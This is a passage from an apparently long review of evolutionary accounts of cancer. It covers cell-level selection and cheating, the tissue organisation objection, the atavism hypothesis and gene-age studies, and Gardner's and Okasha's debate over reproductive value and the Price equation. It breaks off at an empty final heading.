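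Cells pass this test, and so do mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, because some mitochondrial genomes have lost stretches of DNA and replicate faster as a result. The evidence is incomplete for the small circles of DNA found outside the chromosomes in about 17 per cent of tumour samples. These circles vary, pass on their differences and often carry genes that promote cancer. But researchers do not know whether particular circles become common because they are better at multiplying or because they help the cells that contain them.

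Groups of cells may also be units of selection. The intestinal lining consists of tiny pits called crypts, each maintained by a few stem cells. A mutant stem cell can take over its own crypt but has no clear way into the next one. But crypts can divide, so a mutation that makes them divide more often could spread through the lining even if it gave cells no advantage inside a crypt. In Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition in which crypts form in the gullet, mutations in the gene *CDKN2A* spread but have little effect on the risk of cancer.

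Laplane and colleagues suggest that tumours with recognisable crypts may arise when crypts multiply out of control, and disorganised tumours when individual cells do. A tumour contains far fewer crypts than cells, so selection among crypts should produce slower change. This could help explain why patients with well-organised tumours tend to do better, although another reason may be that these tumours retain more of the normal controls on growth. When a tumour loses its crypts, selection shifts from crypts to cells, which the researchers describe as a possible reversal of a major transition. This reversal would undo only one layer of organisation inside the body, because crypts were never independent organisms.

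Metastases offer a more direct test. If selection acts among them, those that are good at producing further metastases should become common, and most metastases should fall on one branch of a family tree of the patient's cancer cells. If the original tumour produced each metastasis separately, they should fall on many branches. Studies have tended to find a single branch, but one lineage in the original tumour could also have produced this pattern. Researchers also know little about how faithfully a new metastasis inherits its parent's traits.

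The same approach limits what biologists can say about conflict between cells and the organism. In Price's equation, the effects of selection at two levels combine only if the next generation inherits them. A tumour's mutations are normally lost when the organism dies, so Laplane and colleagues treat selection among cells and selection among organisms as independent. Some critics conclude that "cheat" is the wrong word for a lineage that has no long-term descendants.

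### The objection that the tissue fails first

The philosophers Marta Bertolaso and Anna Maria Dieli accept that cancer involves a loss of cooperation but dispute its usual explanation. On the standard account, a mutation makes one cell divide too much, its descendants acquire further mutations, and selection favours the most aggressive of them. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017) argue in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* that this account describes metastasis better than the origin of a tumour. Tumour cells compete for oxygen, glucose and space, but it is less clear whether precancerous cells do.

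Their argument draws on a distinction by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Selection can build complex adaptations when success depends mainly on an individual's own traits, but not when it depends mainly on circumstances. How often a cancer cell divides depends heavily on its position and on the nutrients that reach it. Many of its abilities also seem ready-made. Invasive cells, for instance, can use a program that lets embryonic cells detach and migrate, so they do not have to evolve this ability step by step.

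The most striking evidence comes from experiments that change a cell's surroundings. In 1975, Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee put cells from a malignant mouse tumour into early embryos, and the cells contributed to the tissues of normal mice. *Is systems biology a promising approach to resolve controversies in cancer research?* describes experiments in which researchers exposed only the stroma, the supporting tissue, to a carcinogen and then combined it with unexposed epithelial cells, which became cancerous.

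Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein explain such results with the tissue organization field theory. They assume that cells proliferate by default and that tissue organisation restrains them. When normal interactions between the stroma and the epithelium break down, cells begin to multiply, whether or not they carry mutations. Restoring the normal surroundings can reverse the process.

Genome sequencing has given the critics further evidence. Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, point out that healthy tissues contain many supposedly cancer-causing mutations, while some cancers, such as ependymoma, lack consistent ones. Barrett's oesophagus often contains such mutations, but only about 1 per cent of cases progress to cancer.

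### How selection and surroundings can work together

Defenders of the cheating view can accept most of these findings, because selection always depends on the environment. Aktipis and colleagues had already written that cancer requires both cells that cheat and surroundings that are poor at detecting and suppressing them. Mutations in healthy tissue also fit this view. According to Laplane and colleagues, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* spread through the normal lining of the oesophagus but may protect it from cancer. Selection among cells can therefore occur without producing a tumour.

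*Integrating genetic and nongenetic drivers of somatic evolution during carcinogenesis* (Gatenby, Avdieiev and colleagues, 2020) combines the two explanations in one sequence. While local tissue controls determine when a cell divides and dies, the cell cannot evolve independently, and its accumulated mutations do not cause cancer. Once it escapes these controls, its survival depends on its own traits, and selection can act on them. Tissue disruption may therefore create the conditions for selection rather than being an alternative explanation.

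The evolutionary account also does not require every inherited difference to be a mutation. Cells can also pass on patterns of gene activity, and Lucie Laplane and Carlo Maley argue in *The evolutionary theory of cancer* (2024) that the standard model can include non-genetic inheritance. Bertolaso and Dieli concede that selection matters in metastasis, that some mutations spread in normal tissue because selection favours them, and that inherited cancers need a genetic explanation.

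The remaining disagreement is mainly about how tumours begin. If damage to the stroma makes every cell in a patch of tissue divide faster, no cell outgrows its neighbours, and the within-group term in Price's equation stays at zero. Cooperation has then broken down without any cell cheating. Cheating begins when some cells pass on a difference that lets their descendants outgrow the rest, and biologists have rarely been able to observe when that happens in a human tumour.

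## The view that cancer cells revert to ancestral gene programs

Many of a tumour's abilities seem ready-made, and Bertolaso and Dieli took this as a sign that selection among cells did not build them. The atavism hypothesis holds that these abilities are reappearing traits of single-celled or simple multicellular ancestors, whose genes the body still carries. An atavism is a trait that reappears in an individual long after its ancestors lost it, such as a tail in a human baby or teeth in a mutant chicken.

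### Metazoa 1.0 and other versions

Davies and Lineweaver (2011), a physicist and an astrobiologist, gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Cancer tumors as Metazoa 1.0*. They divide the early history of animals into two stages. In the first, which they call Metazoa 1.0 after the zoological name for animals, cells lived in loose colonies from about a billion years ago. The cells stuck together and exchanged chemical signals but divided labour only a little. By 600 million years ago, Metazoa 2.0 had evolved, with many types of cell and a new layer of genes that regulated the older ones. Davies and Lineweaver propose that when mutation or other damage disables the new layer, the older genes take over again, much as a damaged computer starts in safe mode. A tumour would then be a return to the colony rather than to the single cell, so it would undo only the later part of the transition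 to multicellularity.

Davies and Lineweaver base their case partly on how well tumour cells work together, for example in attracting blood vessels that supply the whole tumour. They also point to speed, since a cancer can acquire many abilities within a few years even though most random mutations harm the cell. They compare this to turning over cards at random after someone has laid them out in order, face down, which soon reveals a pattern that the turning did not create. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because a tumour can contain a billion cells and the ones killed by harmful mutations disappear unnoticed, as Davies and Lineweaver themselves point out.

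Other versions differ on which program cancer cells inherited. *Critically assessing atavism, an evolution-centered and deterministic hypothesis on cancer* (Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu, 2024) begins with a 1996 paper by Lucien Israel, who proposed that tumours progress through a coordinated stress response inherited from single-celled organisms. In 2012, Mark Vincent described cancer as life's "Plan B", a survival program present in every cell. He argued that ceaseless division, unstable genomes, resistance to death and an unusual sugar metabolism have no obvious reason to occur together, so one program that produces all of them would be a simpler explanation than a separate chance mutation for each.

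In 2021, Lineweaver, Davies and two colleagues abandoned the idea that a single switch returns cells to an ancestral program. They wrote that cancer is "not a single atavism, but a series of atavisms", in which cells lose multicellular traits one after another. In their account, the genes for older abilities remain in the genome because embryonic development, wound healing and tissue maintenance depend on them.

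These versions contain two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that the genome stores a coordinated ancestral program, normally silent, which runs once something switches it on. In 2016, Davies and David Agus compared it to a genie released from a bottle. The weak claim is that when controls that evolved with multicellularity fail, older functions that never stopped working dominate the cell. The *Volvox* mutants without *regA* fit the weak claim, because their somatic cells start reproducing again when one newer control is missing.

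### Dating a gene by its most distant relative

Both claims depend on knowing which genes are old. Researchers estimate a gene's age with phylostratigraphy, which dates the gene by the most distantly related species that has a recognisable relative of it. One gene that can be dated this way is the human gene *MSH2*, whose protein corrects mismatched letters in newly copied DNA.

1. Researchers search databases of proteins from other mammals, fish, insects, sponges, fungi, plants and bacteria for sequences similar to the human MSH2 protein. They discard matches that could easily occur by chance.
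2. They place the species with matches on an evolutionary tree and find the one most distantly related to humans.
3. They infer that the last common ancestor of humans and that species already had the gene. The branch point on the tree gives the gene its age class, or phylostratum.

*Evolutionary Transcriptomics of Cancer Development* (Ivanov, Afonnikov and colleagues, 2025) dates the gene *MSH2* to the origin of eukaryotes, long before animals existed, and *SPP1*, a gene involved in metastasis, to the origin of placental mammals.

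A gene's estimated age depends on how similar another gene must be to count as its relative. *MSH2* is named after MutS, a bacterial repair protein that it resembles, so a rule based on any detectable similarity would probably date it to the first cells. If a gene combines parts of different ages, such a rule gives it the age of the oldest part. A gene can also seem younger than it is if the distant species in the database have lost it. The estimate applies to the gene's sequence, and its present function may be much more recent.

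### The ages of genes that mutate in cancer

Domazet-Lošo and Tautz (2010), in *Phylostratigraphic tracking of cancer genes*, sorted 20,259 human proteins into 19 age classes. For four lists of cancer genes, they compared the share in each class with the share expected from the whole genome. All four lists had more genes than expected dating to the origin of the first cells and to the origin of animals. A smaller excess dated to the origin of eukaryotes. Genes that first appeared with vertebrates or later were underrepresented.

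The two main peaks correspond to different kinds of gene. "Caretakers" keep the genome stable, and damage to them promotes cancer indirectly by raising the mutation rate. The 224 caretakers in the study were overrepresented only among genes from the first cells. "Gatekeepers" directly affect how cells divide, specialise and die. They include tumour suppressors, whose loss promotes cancer, and oncogenes, which promote it when overactive. The 900 gatekeepers were overrepresented only among genes that date to the origin of animals. Domazet-Lošo and Tautz found the same pattern when they analysed the oncogenes and tumour suppressors separately.

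This supports the weak claim, since many of the controls that fail in cancer seem to have arisen when cells began to form animal bodies. It provides little evidence about a stored program, because the study dated genes that mutate in tumours but did not measure which genes tumours use. The cheating view also predicts that genes for restraining cells arose with multicellularity. The peaks are not unique to cancer either. The same researchers had earlier found similar peaks for genes involved in inherited diseases, although the two lists shared only 10 to 15 per cent of their genes.

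### Whether tumours use older genes

Measuring gene activity comes closer to testing a reversion. Trigos, Pearson and colleagues (2018), in *How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer*, review evidence, including their own 2017 study, that genes inherited from single-celled ancestors are more active in solid tumours and genes that arose in multicellular ancestors are less active. Nagahata and Kawamoto (2023), in *Evolutionary reversion in tumorigenesis*, compared species directly and report that leukaemia cells with faulty polycomb proteins, which normally keep certain genes switched off, resemble single-celled organisms in their gene activity.

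Ivanov and colleagues summarised the activity of all genes in a sample with a single number, the transcriptome age index. If gene *i* belongs to age class *p*, numbered from the oldest, and has activity *e*, then

$$\mathrm{TAI} = \frac{\sum_i p_i e_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

A lower index means that the active genes are older on average. In a sample with only two genes, *MSH2* (class 2) and *SPP1* (class 9), equal activity gives an index of 5.5. If *MSH2* becomes three times as active, the index falls to 3.75. But the index also falls to about 4.3 if *MSH2* stays the same and *SPP1* loses half its activity. A low index can therefore mean that younger genes have become less active, even if older ones have not become more active.

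The study covered 5,057 tumour samples and 498 healthy samples from nine types of cancer. Most tumours had a lower index than the corresponding healthy tissue. When the researchers grouped the genes by age, the oldest tended to be more active in tumours, while those that arose between the first multicellular organisms and the bony vertebrates tended to be less active.

The trend across cancer stages was less consistent. If cancers reverted step by step to older gene programs, later-stage tumours should use older genes than earlier-stage ones. In liver, bladder and breast cancer, the index was lowest in the middle stages and rose again in the last. Colorectal and kidney cancers showed the opposite pattern, and the other four types showed no significant pattern. Some young genes, including *SPP1*, became more than 3.5 times as active in advanced lung, prostate and breast cancers. Ivanov and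 colleagues conclude that tumours switch between old and young genes as they progress.

### Cell division as a competing explanation

A tumour usually contains more dividing cells than the tissue around it, and most of the genes that run cell division are evolutionarily old. A comparison of the two tissues will therefore tend to show more activity from old genes in the tumour, whatever caused the cells to divide. For example, Ivanov and colleagues found that the activity of *MSH2* rose more than fourfold in the middle stages of cancer, but this gene encodes a protein that corrects DNA copying errors, and cells need more of it when they copy their DNA more often. A healing wound could also show more activity from old genes, because its cells are dividing too.

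Vinogradov and Anatskaya (2023), in *Systemic Alterations of Cancer Cells and Their Boost by Polyploidization*, confirmed that genes for cell division and stress response are mainly of single-celled origin. They also found that the genes whose activity rises most in cancer cells are involved in producing energy and making proteins, which growing cells must do. These functions are also old, so correcting for cell division alone does not remove the whole problem.

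Trigos and colleagues answer in their review that the change goes beyond basic functions, because tumours also activate old genes that animals came to use in mainly multicellular processes. Stem cells divide too, but some of their stress and metabolic genes change in the opposite direction from those of tumours. Rapid division therefore does not fully explain the change, but these findings do not show that the genes belong to one inherited program.

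### Reversion or loss of specialisation

Another explanation is dedifferentiation, in which a specialised cell becomes more like the stem cells from which it developed. This would reverse development rather than evolution. The two are hard to tell apart because they change many of the same genes.

Alexander Vinogradov and Olga Anatskaya compared them directly in a study of single cells, published in the *International Journal of Cancer* in 2025. According to Klement (2026), in *Cancer as an evolutionary reversal*, a commentary on their work, they used data on gene activity in more than 18,000 cells and calculated three scores for each:

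- the activity of genes from the two oldest age classes relative to all other genes;
- the activity of PluriNet, a set of genes associated with stem cells;
- the activity of genes involved in cell division.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how well each score predicts a cell's type when the other scores stay the same. In 18 comparisons of normal stem cells with specialised cells, a higher PluriNet score always predicted a stem cell, while the old-gene score generally had no significant effect. But in 20 comparisons of cancer cells with normal cells or of metastatic with primary cancer cells, a higher old-gene score always predicted the cancerous or metastatic cell, while the PluriNet score had a negative or non-significant effect in all but one.

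This regression is the most direct evidence that cancer involves more than a return to a stem-like state, and it accounts for cell division. Among cells with equal old-gene and cell-division scores, a higher PluriNet score did not usually point to cancer, but cancer cells may still have stem-like features. PluriNet is also based on pluripotent stem cells, which can form any tissue, and a tumour cell can lose some of its specialisation without becoming pluripotent.

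Two other studies by the same researchers make it harder to separate reversion from dedifferentiation. Vinogradov and Anatskaya (2022), in *Cellular Biogenetic Law and Its Distortion by Protein Interactions*, found that as embryonic stem cells begin to specialise, genes of single-celled origin become less active and many multicellular genes become more active, even after allowing for cell division. Undoing these early steps could therefore raise the old-gene score by itself. Vinogradov and Anatskaya (2025), in *Polyploid giant cancer cells (PGCC)*, studied cancer cells with extra sets of chromosomes. In the common kind of these cells, both old genes and stem-cell genes were more active than in cancer cells with the usual two sets, so reversion and dedifferentiation may happen together.

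### Old and new genes lose their usual coordination

If newer genes no longer control older ones properly, as the weak claim holds, older genes should become more active and the two groups should stop working together in the usual way. Trigos, Bongiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of metazoan gene regulatory networks in cancer*, tested the second prediction with samples from 31 types of solid tumour, along with normal tissue for 16 of them. They grouped genes into modules whose activity rises and falls together across patients, which suggests joint regulation. A module counted as unicellular or multicellular if it contained significantly more genes of that origin than expected, and as mixed otherwise.

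| Type of module | Normal tissue (337 modules) | Tumours (1,166 modules) |
|---|---|---|
| Unicellular | 25% | 16% |
| Multicellular | 34% | 18% |
| Mixed | 41% | 66% |

Mixed modules were also the least likely to have a counterpart in normal tissue. This suggests that tumours create new connections between old and new genes as well as losing existing ones. One cause may be genes that many tumours carry in extra copies. These made up at least a tenth of the genes in 51 of the tumour modules but in only 2 of the normal ones.

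Part of the difference in the table may be a statistical effect of module size. Tumour modules averaged 163 genes and normal modules 278, and a smaller module is less likely to show a significant excess of either kind of gene. More tumour modules would then count as mixed even if their composition were similar to that of normal modules.

The change seems to increase as the disease progresses. In prostate cancer, 23 per cent of modules in low-grade tumours differed moderately or strongly from those in normal tissue, while 76 per cent of modules in high-grade tumours differed that much from those in low-grade tumours. The high-grade group had only seven samples, too few to estimate thousands of correlations reliably. A comparison of 50 melanomas with 27 benign moles gave a similar result from a larger sample, and mixed modules again changed the most.

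Trigos and colleagues interpret their results as a loss of balance between old and newer genes. In their view, healthy regulation coordinates the two rather than simply suppressing the old genes, which every cell needs, and cancer can emerge when this coordination breaks down.

### Objections to a stored program

Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu mostly criticize the strong claim. They point out that unused genes decay because nothing removes the mutations that damage them. Myxobacteria, which normally move and feed in groups, quickly lost their social behaviour in laboratory conditions where it was useless, and cavefish have repeatedly lost their eyes. Davies and Lineweaver cite hen's teeth as proof that lost traits can return, but birds lost their teeth about 60 million years ago. The genes of Metazoa 1.0 would have had to survive suppression for ten times as long.

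Selection could not have preserved an ancestral gene program for its role in cancer, because a tumour cell's brief survival does not help the organism reproduce. Selection can maintain the genes if embryonic development or wound healing requires them, but then they are ordinary working genes, and it is unclear what is ancestral about their activity in a tumour.

The picture of a new layer of genes on top of an old one is also too simple, because multicellularity evolved largely by co-option, in which existing genes took on new functions. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, far fewer than biologists once expected. In one experiment, replacing the *Rb* gene in the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* with the version from its colonial relative *Gonium* was enough to make the alga form colonies. If the same gene can function in both single-celled and colonial life, removing a "multicellular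 layer" would not leave an intact older program underneath.

Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu also object that nobody has specified the program. Different versions trace it to bacteria, a single-celled relative of animals, an early colony or possibly a ciliate, and each ancestor would imply different genes. The program's purpose is also uncertain. Israel and Vincent emphasise survival, but single-celled organisms usually stop dividing under stress, while tumour cells continue. If reactivating a survival program were enough to cause cancer, adult nematode worms, whose somatic cells no longer divide, should get it too, but they do not.

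### Which version survives

The 2021 serial version avoids the problem that unused genes decay, since the genes it invokes are still in use. But Vincent's argument from simplicity no longer supports it. If cancer requires many separate reversions, something must again explain why they so often occur together, and selection among cells is the obvious candidate. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu conclude that the hypothesis has moved close to the standard account of mutation and selection that it was meant to replace.

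In a 2023 paper, Vinogradov and Anatskaya proposed that a cell could reach a coordinated state even if selection had not preserved a program for it. They describe this state as an "attractor", a stable pattern of activity towards which a disturbed cell tends to move. Old proteins lie at the centre of the network of protein interactions and have more partners than young ones. The researchers simulated random steps through this network, starting from the youngest proteins, and found that the walks ended among the oldest ones more often than expected from their number.

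The simulation does not establish that cells behave this way. A long random walk through any connected network of two-way links visits each point in proportion to its number of links, so the result mostly reflects the fact that old proteins have many partners. The same paper reports that old genes are more active than young ones even in normal cells, which fits a shift in the balance between old and young genes much better than the activation of a silent program.

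Other researchers have looked for a middle position. In *Cancer adaptations*, Thomas, Ujvari, Vincent and colleagues (2017) suggest that atavism and new adaptation through selection may be two ends of a continuum. Capp and Thomas (2020) argue that cancer cells resemble single-celled organisms mainly in how they use random variation in cellular processes to specialise and multiply, which requires no stored ancestral program.

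The evidence therefore supports the weak claim, that newer controls fail and older functions come to dominate. This claim is compatible with the cheating view, because selection can favour cells in which these controls have failed, and with the tissue view, because damaged surroundings can disrupt the controls without a mutation. The evidence does not yet show a consistent order of failure. Davies and Lineweaver predicted that cancers would lose abilities in roughly the reverse of the order in which those abilities evolved, but the mixed trends that Ivanov and colleagues found across nine cancers do not support this prediction.

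The strong claim would need different evidence. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu propose that its supporters identify the program's key genes, show that removing them prevents cancer or some of its properties, and find out whether healthy bodies ever use them. The last step is essential because removing a gene that every dividing cell needs would stop a tumour whether or not cancer is an atavism.

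## The objection that cancer is an evolutionary dead end

The cheating view and the atavism hypothesis both link cancer to an old conflict between cells and the bodies they form. *The real war on cancer*, an article on the evolution of tumour suppression, calls this conflict "inevitable". On this view, selection among cells favours cancer, but selection among organisms opposes it.

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner rejected this view in 2015, as did Max Shpak and Jie Lu in 2016. They argue that cancer is an evolutionary dead end because an ordinary tumour dies with its host. However fast its cells multiply, they add nothing to later generations, so selection among organisms has no opposing force to overcome.

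### Reproductive value

The argument relies on reproductive value, a measure of evolutionary success that Ronald Fisher described in 1930. The reproductive value of a class of cells or organisms is the share of the long-run gene pool that it is expected to contribute. The number of offspring can be a poor guide to this share. In a population with nine females for every male, each offspring still has one mother and one father, so each sex supplies half of the genes on most chromosomes. One male then has the same reproductive value as nine females, and a parent who produces sons leaves more genes to later generations than one who produces the same number of daughters.

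Biologists calculate reproductive value as if genes had no effect on fitness, because a gene can become more common through luck alone. A useless mutation in an egg cell may reach thousands of descendants while the same mutation in a skin cell disappears, even though selection has not favoured either copy. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) excludes such luck by sorting individuals into classes whose members differ only genetically, measuring selection within each class, and weighting the result by the class's reproductive value.

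An animal's cells form two such classes, the germline and the soma. Somatic lineages end with the organism, so only the germline has reproductive value. Healthy liver cells have no more of it than cancer cells do. Selection can still shape somatic cells through the inherited genes they share with the germline, as it shapes sterile worker insects through their fertile relatives. Gardner (2015) makes an exception only for transmissible cancers, which can outlive their first host.

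### The Price equation with two classes of cells

Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, a letter to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, gives the soma a small reproductive value ε and the germline the remaining 1 − ε. With class 1 as the germline and class 2 as the soma, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar{g} = (1-\varepsilon)\Big(\mathrm{cov}(W_1,G_1) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{cov}_k(w_1,g_1)]\Big) + \varepsilon\Big(\mathrm{cov}(W_2,G_2) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{cov}_k(w_2,g_2)]\Big)$$

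The left side is the change that natural selection causes in the average value of a genetic trait *g*. In each large bracket, the first term is selection between organisms and the second is selection within them, as in the simpler Price equation. Relative fitness, *w*, is a cell's expected number of descendants divided by the average for its class. *W* and *G* are the averages of *w* and *g* over one organism's cells of that class.

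As an example with invented numbers, let *g* be 1 for a cell with a mutation that loosens control of division and 0 for any other cell. Ten per cent of all somatic cells in the population carry the mutation, mostly because it arose during life, and these cells leave three times as many daughter cells as the others. Their share of somatic cells rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent, so the somatic bracket equals +0.15.

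Two per cent of the organisms inherited the mutation in every cell. They get cancer early and leave about half as many offspring as the others, so the mutation's share of the germline falls to about 1 per cent. The germline bracket is therefore about −0.01.

| Weight of the soma (ε) | Germline contribution | Somatic contribution | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.009 | +0.015 | +0.006 |
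| 0.01 | −0.0099 | +0.0015 | −0.0084 |
| 0.0001 | −0.009999 | +0.000015 | −0.009984 |
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

Selection in the soma is 15 times as strong as selection in the germline, but it determines the direction of change only if its weight, ε, is above about 6 per cent. At a realistic weight, stronger selection would make little difference. If mutant cells replaced every normal cell in the soma, the somatic bracket would rise to 0.9, which would add less than a millionth to the total at a weight of one in a million.

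Gardner allows a weight above zero because any cancer has a tiny chance of becoming transmissible and people can keep cancer cells alive indefinitely in the laboratory, but considers the resulting term too small to matter scientifically. However, the weight measures only the effect on later generations, so the tumour in the last row of the table grows just as fast as the one in the first and harms the patient just as much.

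### What follows if the argument is right

According to Okasha's *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2024), Gardner, Shpak and Lu conclude that cancer is not a true case of multilevel selection, that cancer cells are not cheats, and that defences against cancer are not really like the mechanisms that enforce cooperation in social groups.

A worker honeybee can lay an unfertilised egg that develops into a male, but other workers often remove such eggs. A worker whose egg escapes removal passes on her genes, so this policing affects which genes reach the next generation. An immune cell that kills a tumour cell also protects the body, but the tumour cell would have had no long-term descendants even if it had survived.

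The biologist Charles Goodnight objected in 2015 that cancer cells multiply and pass on their traits, which is all that selection within an organism requires. Goodnight thought Gardner had missed this by assigning fitness only to whole organisms. Gardner replied in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection* that the choice of level makes no difference, because even if only cells have reproductive value, all of it belongs to germline cells. Gardner also accepted that cancer can influence evolution indirectly. Organisms that resist tumours leave more offspring, so selection among organisms favours defences against cancer.

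### Okasha's three doubts and Gardner's answers

Okasha calls the dead-end argument "powerful but not decisive" and gives three reasons to doubt that it settles the matter. Gardner answered them in the letter of August 2024, and Okasha published a reply that September.

Okasha first points out that some of what biologists call multilevel selection does not involve genes. Customs, for example, might spread because the groups that follow them prosper. A theory restricted to genes may therefore be a poor basis for deciding what counts as multilevel selection. Gardner answers that the claim about cancer was meant only in the strict sense of the genetical theory, and that Price's general theory of selection covers much more. Okasha takes this to suggest that cancer might qualify as multilevel selection in some other legitimate sense, which would make the disagreement largely verbal.

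A more practical doubt concerns the clonal evolution model, the standard account of tumours as competing cell lineages, which underlies much cancer research. Okasha argues that if the growth of cancer cells is not selection, the model must be wrong. Gardner disagrees, arguing that competition among the lineages has its own selection covariance, "including in the strict genetical sense", but that this covariance has no weight in the evolution of the species.

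Okasha still has a doubt, which comes from applying the argument to species. Most species eventually die out without giving rise to new ones, so their organisms are dead ends too. Yet a species of moth can clearly evolve darker wings by natural selection before it goes extinct. Gardner agrees that selection within such a species is real, but again says that it has no effect on the long-term evolution of the larger group of species.

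Okasha objects that these answers contradict what Gardner wrote in 2015. Gardner stated in the original article that the proliferation of cancerous tissue "cannot correspond to selection in the strict sense of the genetical theory", but accepts in the letter that it can. Okasha concludes that Gardner seems undecided on this point.

The charge is fair for that sentence. But in a reply to Goodnight, also from 2015, Gardner makes the weaker claim that the growth of cancer cells cannot be part of *multilevel* selection, which is close to the position in the 2024 letter. The weaker claim also fits the mathematics better, because the equation includes a term for selection among somatic cells. Multiplying that term by zero removes its effect on the total but does not show that the cells never competed.

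### Okasha's argument from history

Okasha's main reply to the dead-end argument concerns the origin of multicellular life. He argues that if Buss was right about how multicellularity evolved, or if cancer is an atavism, biologists have good reason to describe cancer as a conflict between levels of selection, even though its cells leave no descendants. Okasha complains that Gardner's letter omits this argument.

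In Buss's theory, a cell lineage that outgrew its neighbours in an ancient embryo could take over the germline and reach the next generation. Selection among cells therefore mattered in evolution, and modern development evolved partly to contain it. If so, a tumour would be a late outbreak of the same behaviour, which no longer carries the lineage into the next generation.

If cancer is an atavism, the tumour's abilities would be adaptations that evolved when each cell reproduced for itself, and the controls that restrain them would be adaptations of the body. Selection on cells and selection on bodies would then have produced the two sides of the conflict, although at different times.

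Neither condition is well established. Bourke argues that the first multicellular groups were too small to contain many mutants, which counts against Buss's view, and Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu object to the idea of a stored ancestral program. The weaker form of atavism has better support and may be enough for Okasha's purpose, since the machinery of cell division did evolve among single cells. But healthy cells use this machinery too. On this weaker form, the conflict would lie in the history of the traits and would not show that selection now acts on them at two levels.

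Bertolaso and Dieli make a related point about timescales. Even if cooperation among cells could only have evolved through multilevel selection, it does not follow that the cells of a modern body easily turn back into a population of competitors. Claims about how bodies evolved and claims about what happens inside one patient need separate evidence.

### One process or two

Okasha's letter attributes the confusion to a failure to distinguish two situations. In the first, a single process of multilevel selection, both levels contribute to the same evolutionary change. In the second, each level has its own process with its own result. These processes usually run on different timescales, although one may affect the other.

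In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, selection within groups and selection between groups are parts of a single process. A strain that takes more than its share of the spores gains within its group, but it loses between groups if its groups produce fewer spores. Both effects change how common the strain's genes are in the next generation, so they can be added together.

In cancer, selection among cells changes which lineages make up a patient's tumour over months or years, while selection among organisms changes how common genes for tumour suppression are in the species over thousands of generations. The first process affects the second when a tumour kills a patient who would otherwise have had more children, but the tumour's mutations do not enter the species' gene pool.

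Okasha accepts that cancer belongs in this second category, which concedes Gardner's central claim about evolution across generations but leaves open whether the word "conflict" is still useful. Laplane and colleagues also treat the two processes as independent, and they include Athena Aktipis and Carlo Maley, two leading proponents of the cheating view. In *The evolution of failure*, Lean and Plutynski (2015) defend a multilevel account that can accommodate the distinction. They describe cancer as both a by-product of selection at other levels and itself subject to selection at several levels.

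### "Short-sighted" cheats

Howe and colleagues take a position between Gardner's view and the cheating view. They suggest that cancer cells could be called "short-sighted" cheats, which do well within their group but cannot pass anything on to future groups. They compare these cells with mutant viruses that flourish inside one host but cannot infect another. Ordinary cheats, such as bees that steal nectar without pollinating the flower, can leave offspring that inherit the habit.

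On this view, selection does occur among cancer cells, but it can produce only simple adaptations. Howe and colleagues give three reasons.

1. **Selection is brief.** Tumour cells can adapt to different parts of a tumour or become better at spreading, but a complex structure such as an eye needs selection to accumulate small improvements over a vast number of generations. Whatever a tumour has evolved disappears when the patient dies.
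2. **The target keeps moving.** Conditions in a tumour differ from place to place and change as it grows, often too quickly for cells to adapt to them.
3. **Cancer cells usually stay in one host.** A useful mutation in one patient's tumour cannot spread to tumours in other patients, so improvements from different tumours never come together.

Work on the stages of cancer supports the second reason. Laplane and colleagues report that mutations for rapid division may be most useful to a cell early in a tumour's growth, while mutations that help it invade tissue or evade the immune system may become useful later. The value of a mutation also depends on earlier ones. While the gene *TP53* works, many new mutations trigger the cell's death, but a cell that has lost *TP53* can survive them. A tumour can therefore build on earlier changes to some extent, so cumulative selection is still possible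 when selection pressures change.

The limits on complexity do not make tumours easy to treat. The chemotherapy drug methotrexate blocks an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. Laplane and colleagues cite work by Robert Schimke and others in which cancer cells became resistant to the drug because small circles of DNA outside their chromosomes carried extra copies of the gene for this enzyme. Copying an existing gene is a simple adaptation, but it can be enough to make the treatment fail.

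Genes for defences against cancer, by contrast, have passed through the germline for many generations, so selection has had time to refine these defences and balance them against growth, reproduction and protection from infection. Howe and colleagues describe tumours as a mirror image of these defences, because cancers arise where the defences are weakest. This could help explain why tumours in different patients have so much in common. The patients inherited similar defences with similar gaps, so their tumours can develop along similar lines without a shared program.

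### Which disagreements are verbal

Much of the dispute disappears when the population and period are specified. In Gardner's general account, any claim about selection has to specify an "arena", the set of individuals among which selection acts. Selection among cells is real and measurable when the arena is one patient's tumour over several years, but the same competition contributes almost nothing when the arena is the human species over many generations. Gardner and Okasha accept both statements, so whether to call tumour growth "natural selection" is mostly a choice of words.

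Whether cancer cells count as "cheats" also depends on the definition. An advantage within one lifetime is enough under the definition that Aktipis and colleagues use, but a definition that required long-term descendants would exclude nearly all cancer cells. The choice between them doesn't affect predictions about how a tumour will grow.

Other parts of the dispute are factual. If the dead-end argument is correct, tumours and defences cannot be in an evolutionary arms race in which both sides improve over generations. Bees can evolve better ways to get their eggs past policing, because the eggs that escape can leave descendants. Tumour cells that evolve a new way to evade the immune system leave no descendants in later patients, whose tumours have to evolve it again. Ordinary cancers should therefore not have become better at defeating their host species' defences over time, although those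 defences may have changed a great deal.

The argument also predicts that complex abilities in tumours are existing functions of the genome, such as the embryonic program for cell migration, used in the wrong place or at the wrong time. A complex ability with no source in healthy development or in the organism's ancestry would be strong evidence that selection among tumour cells can achieve more than Howe and colleagues think.

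Buss's claim that competing cell lineages shaped early development is also a factual one. It does not depend on how anyone defines selection, and the fate of modern tumours cannot settle it, because a cell behaviour that is a dead end today could have evolved when it helped cell lineages reach the next generation.

Reeve and Pfennig, in *Evolution of transmissible cancers*, object that the dead-end argument overlooks transmissible cancers. These cancers do limit where the argument applies, but Gardner exempted them from the start, so they do not refute the claim about ordinary tumours.

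### What this means for "reversal"

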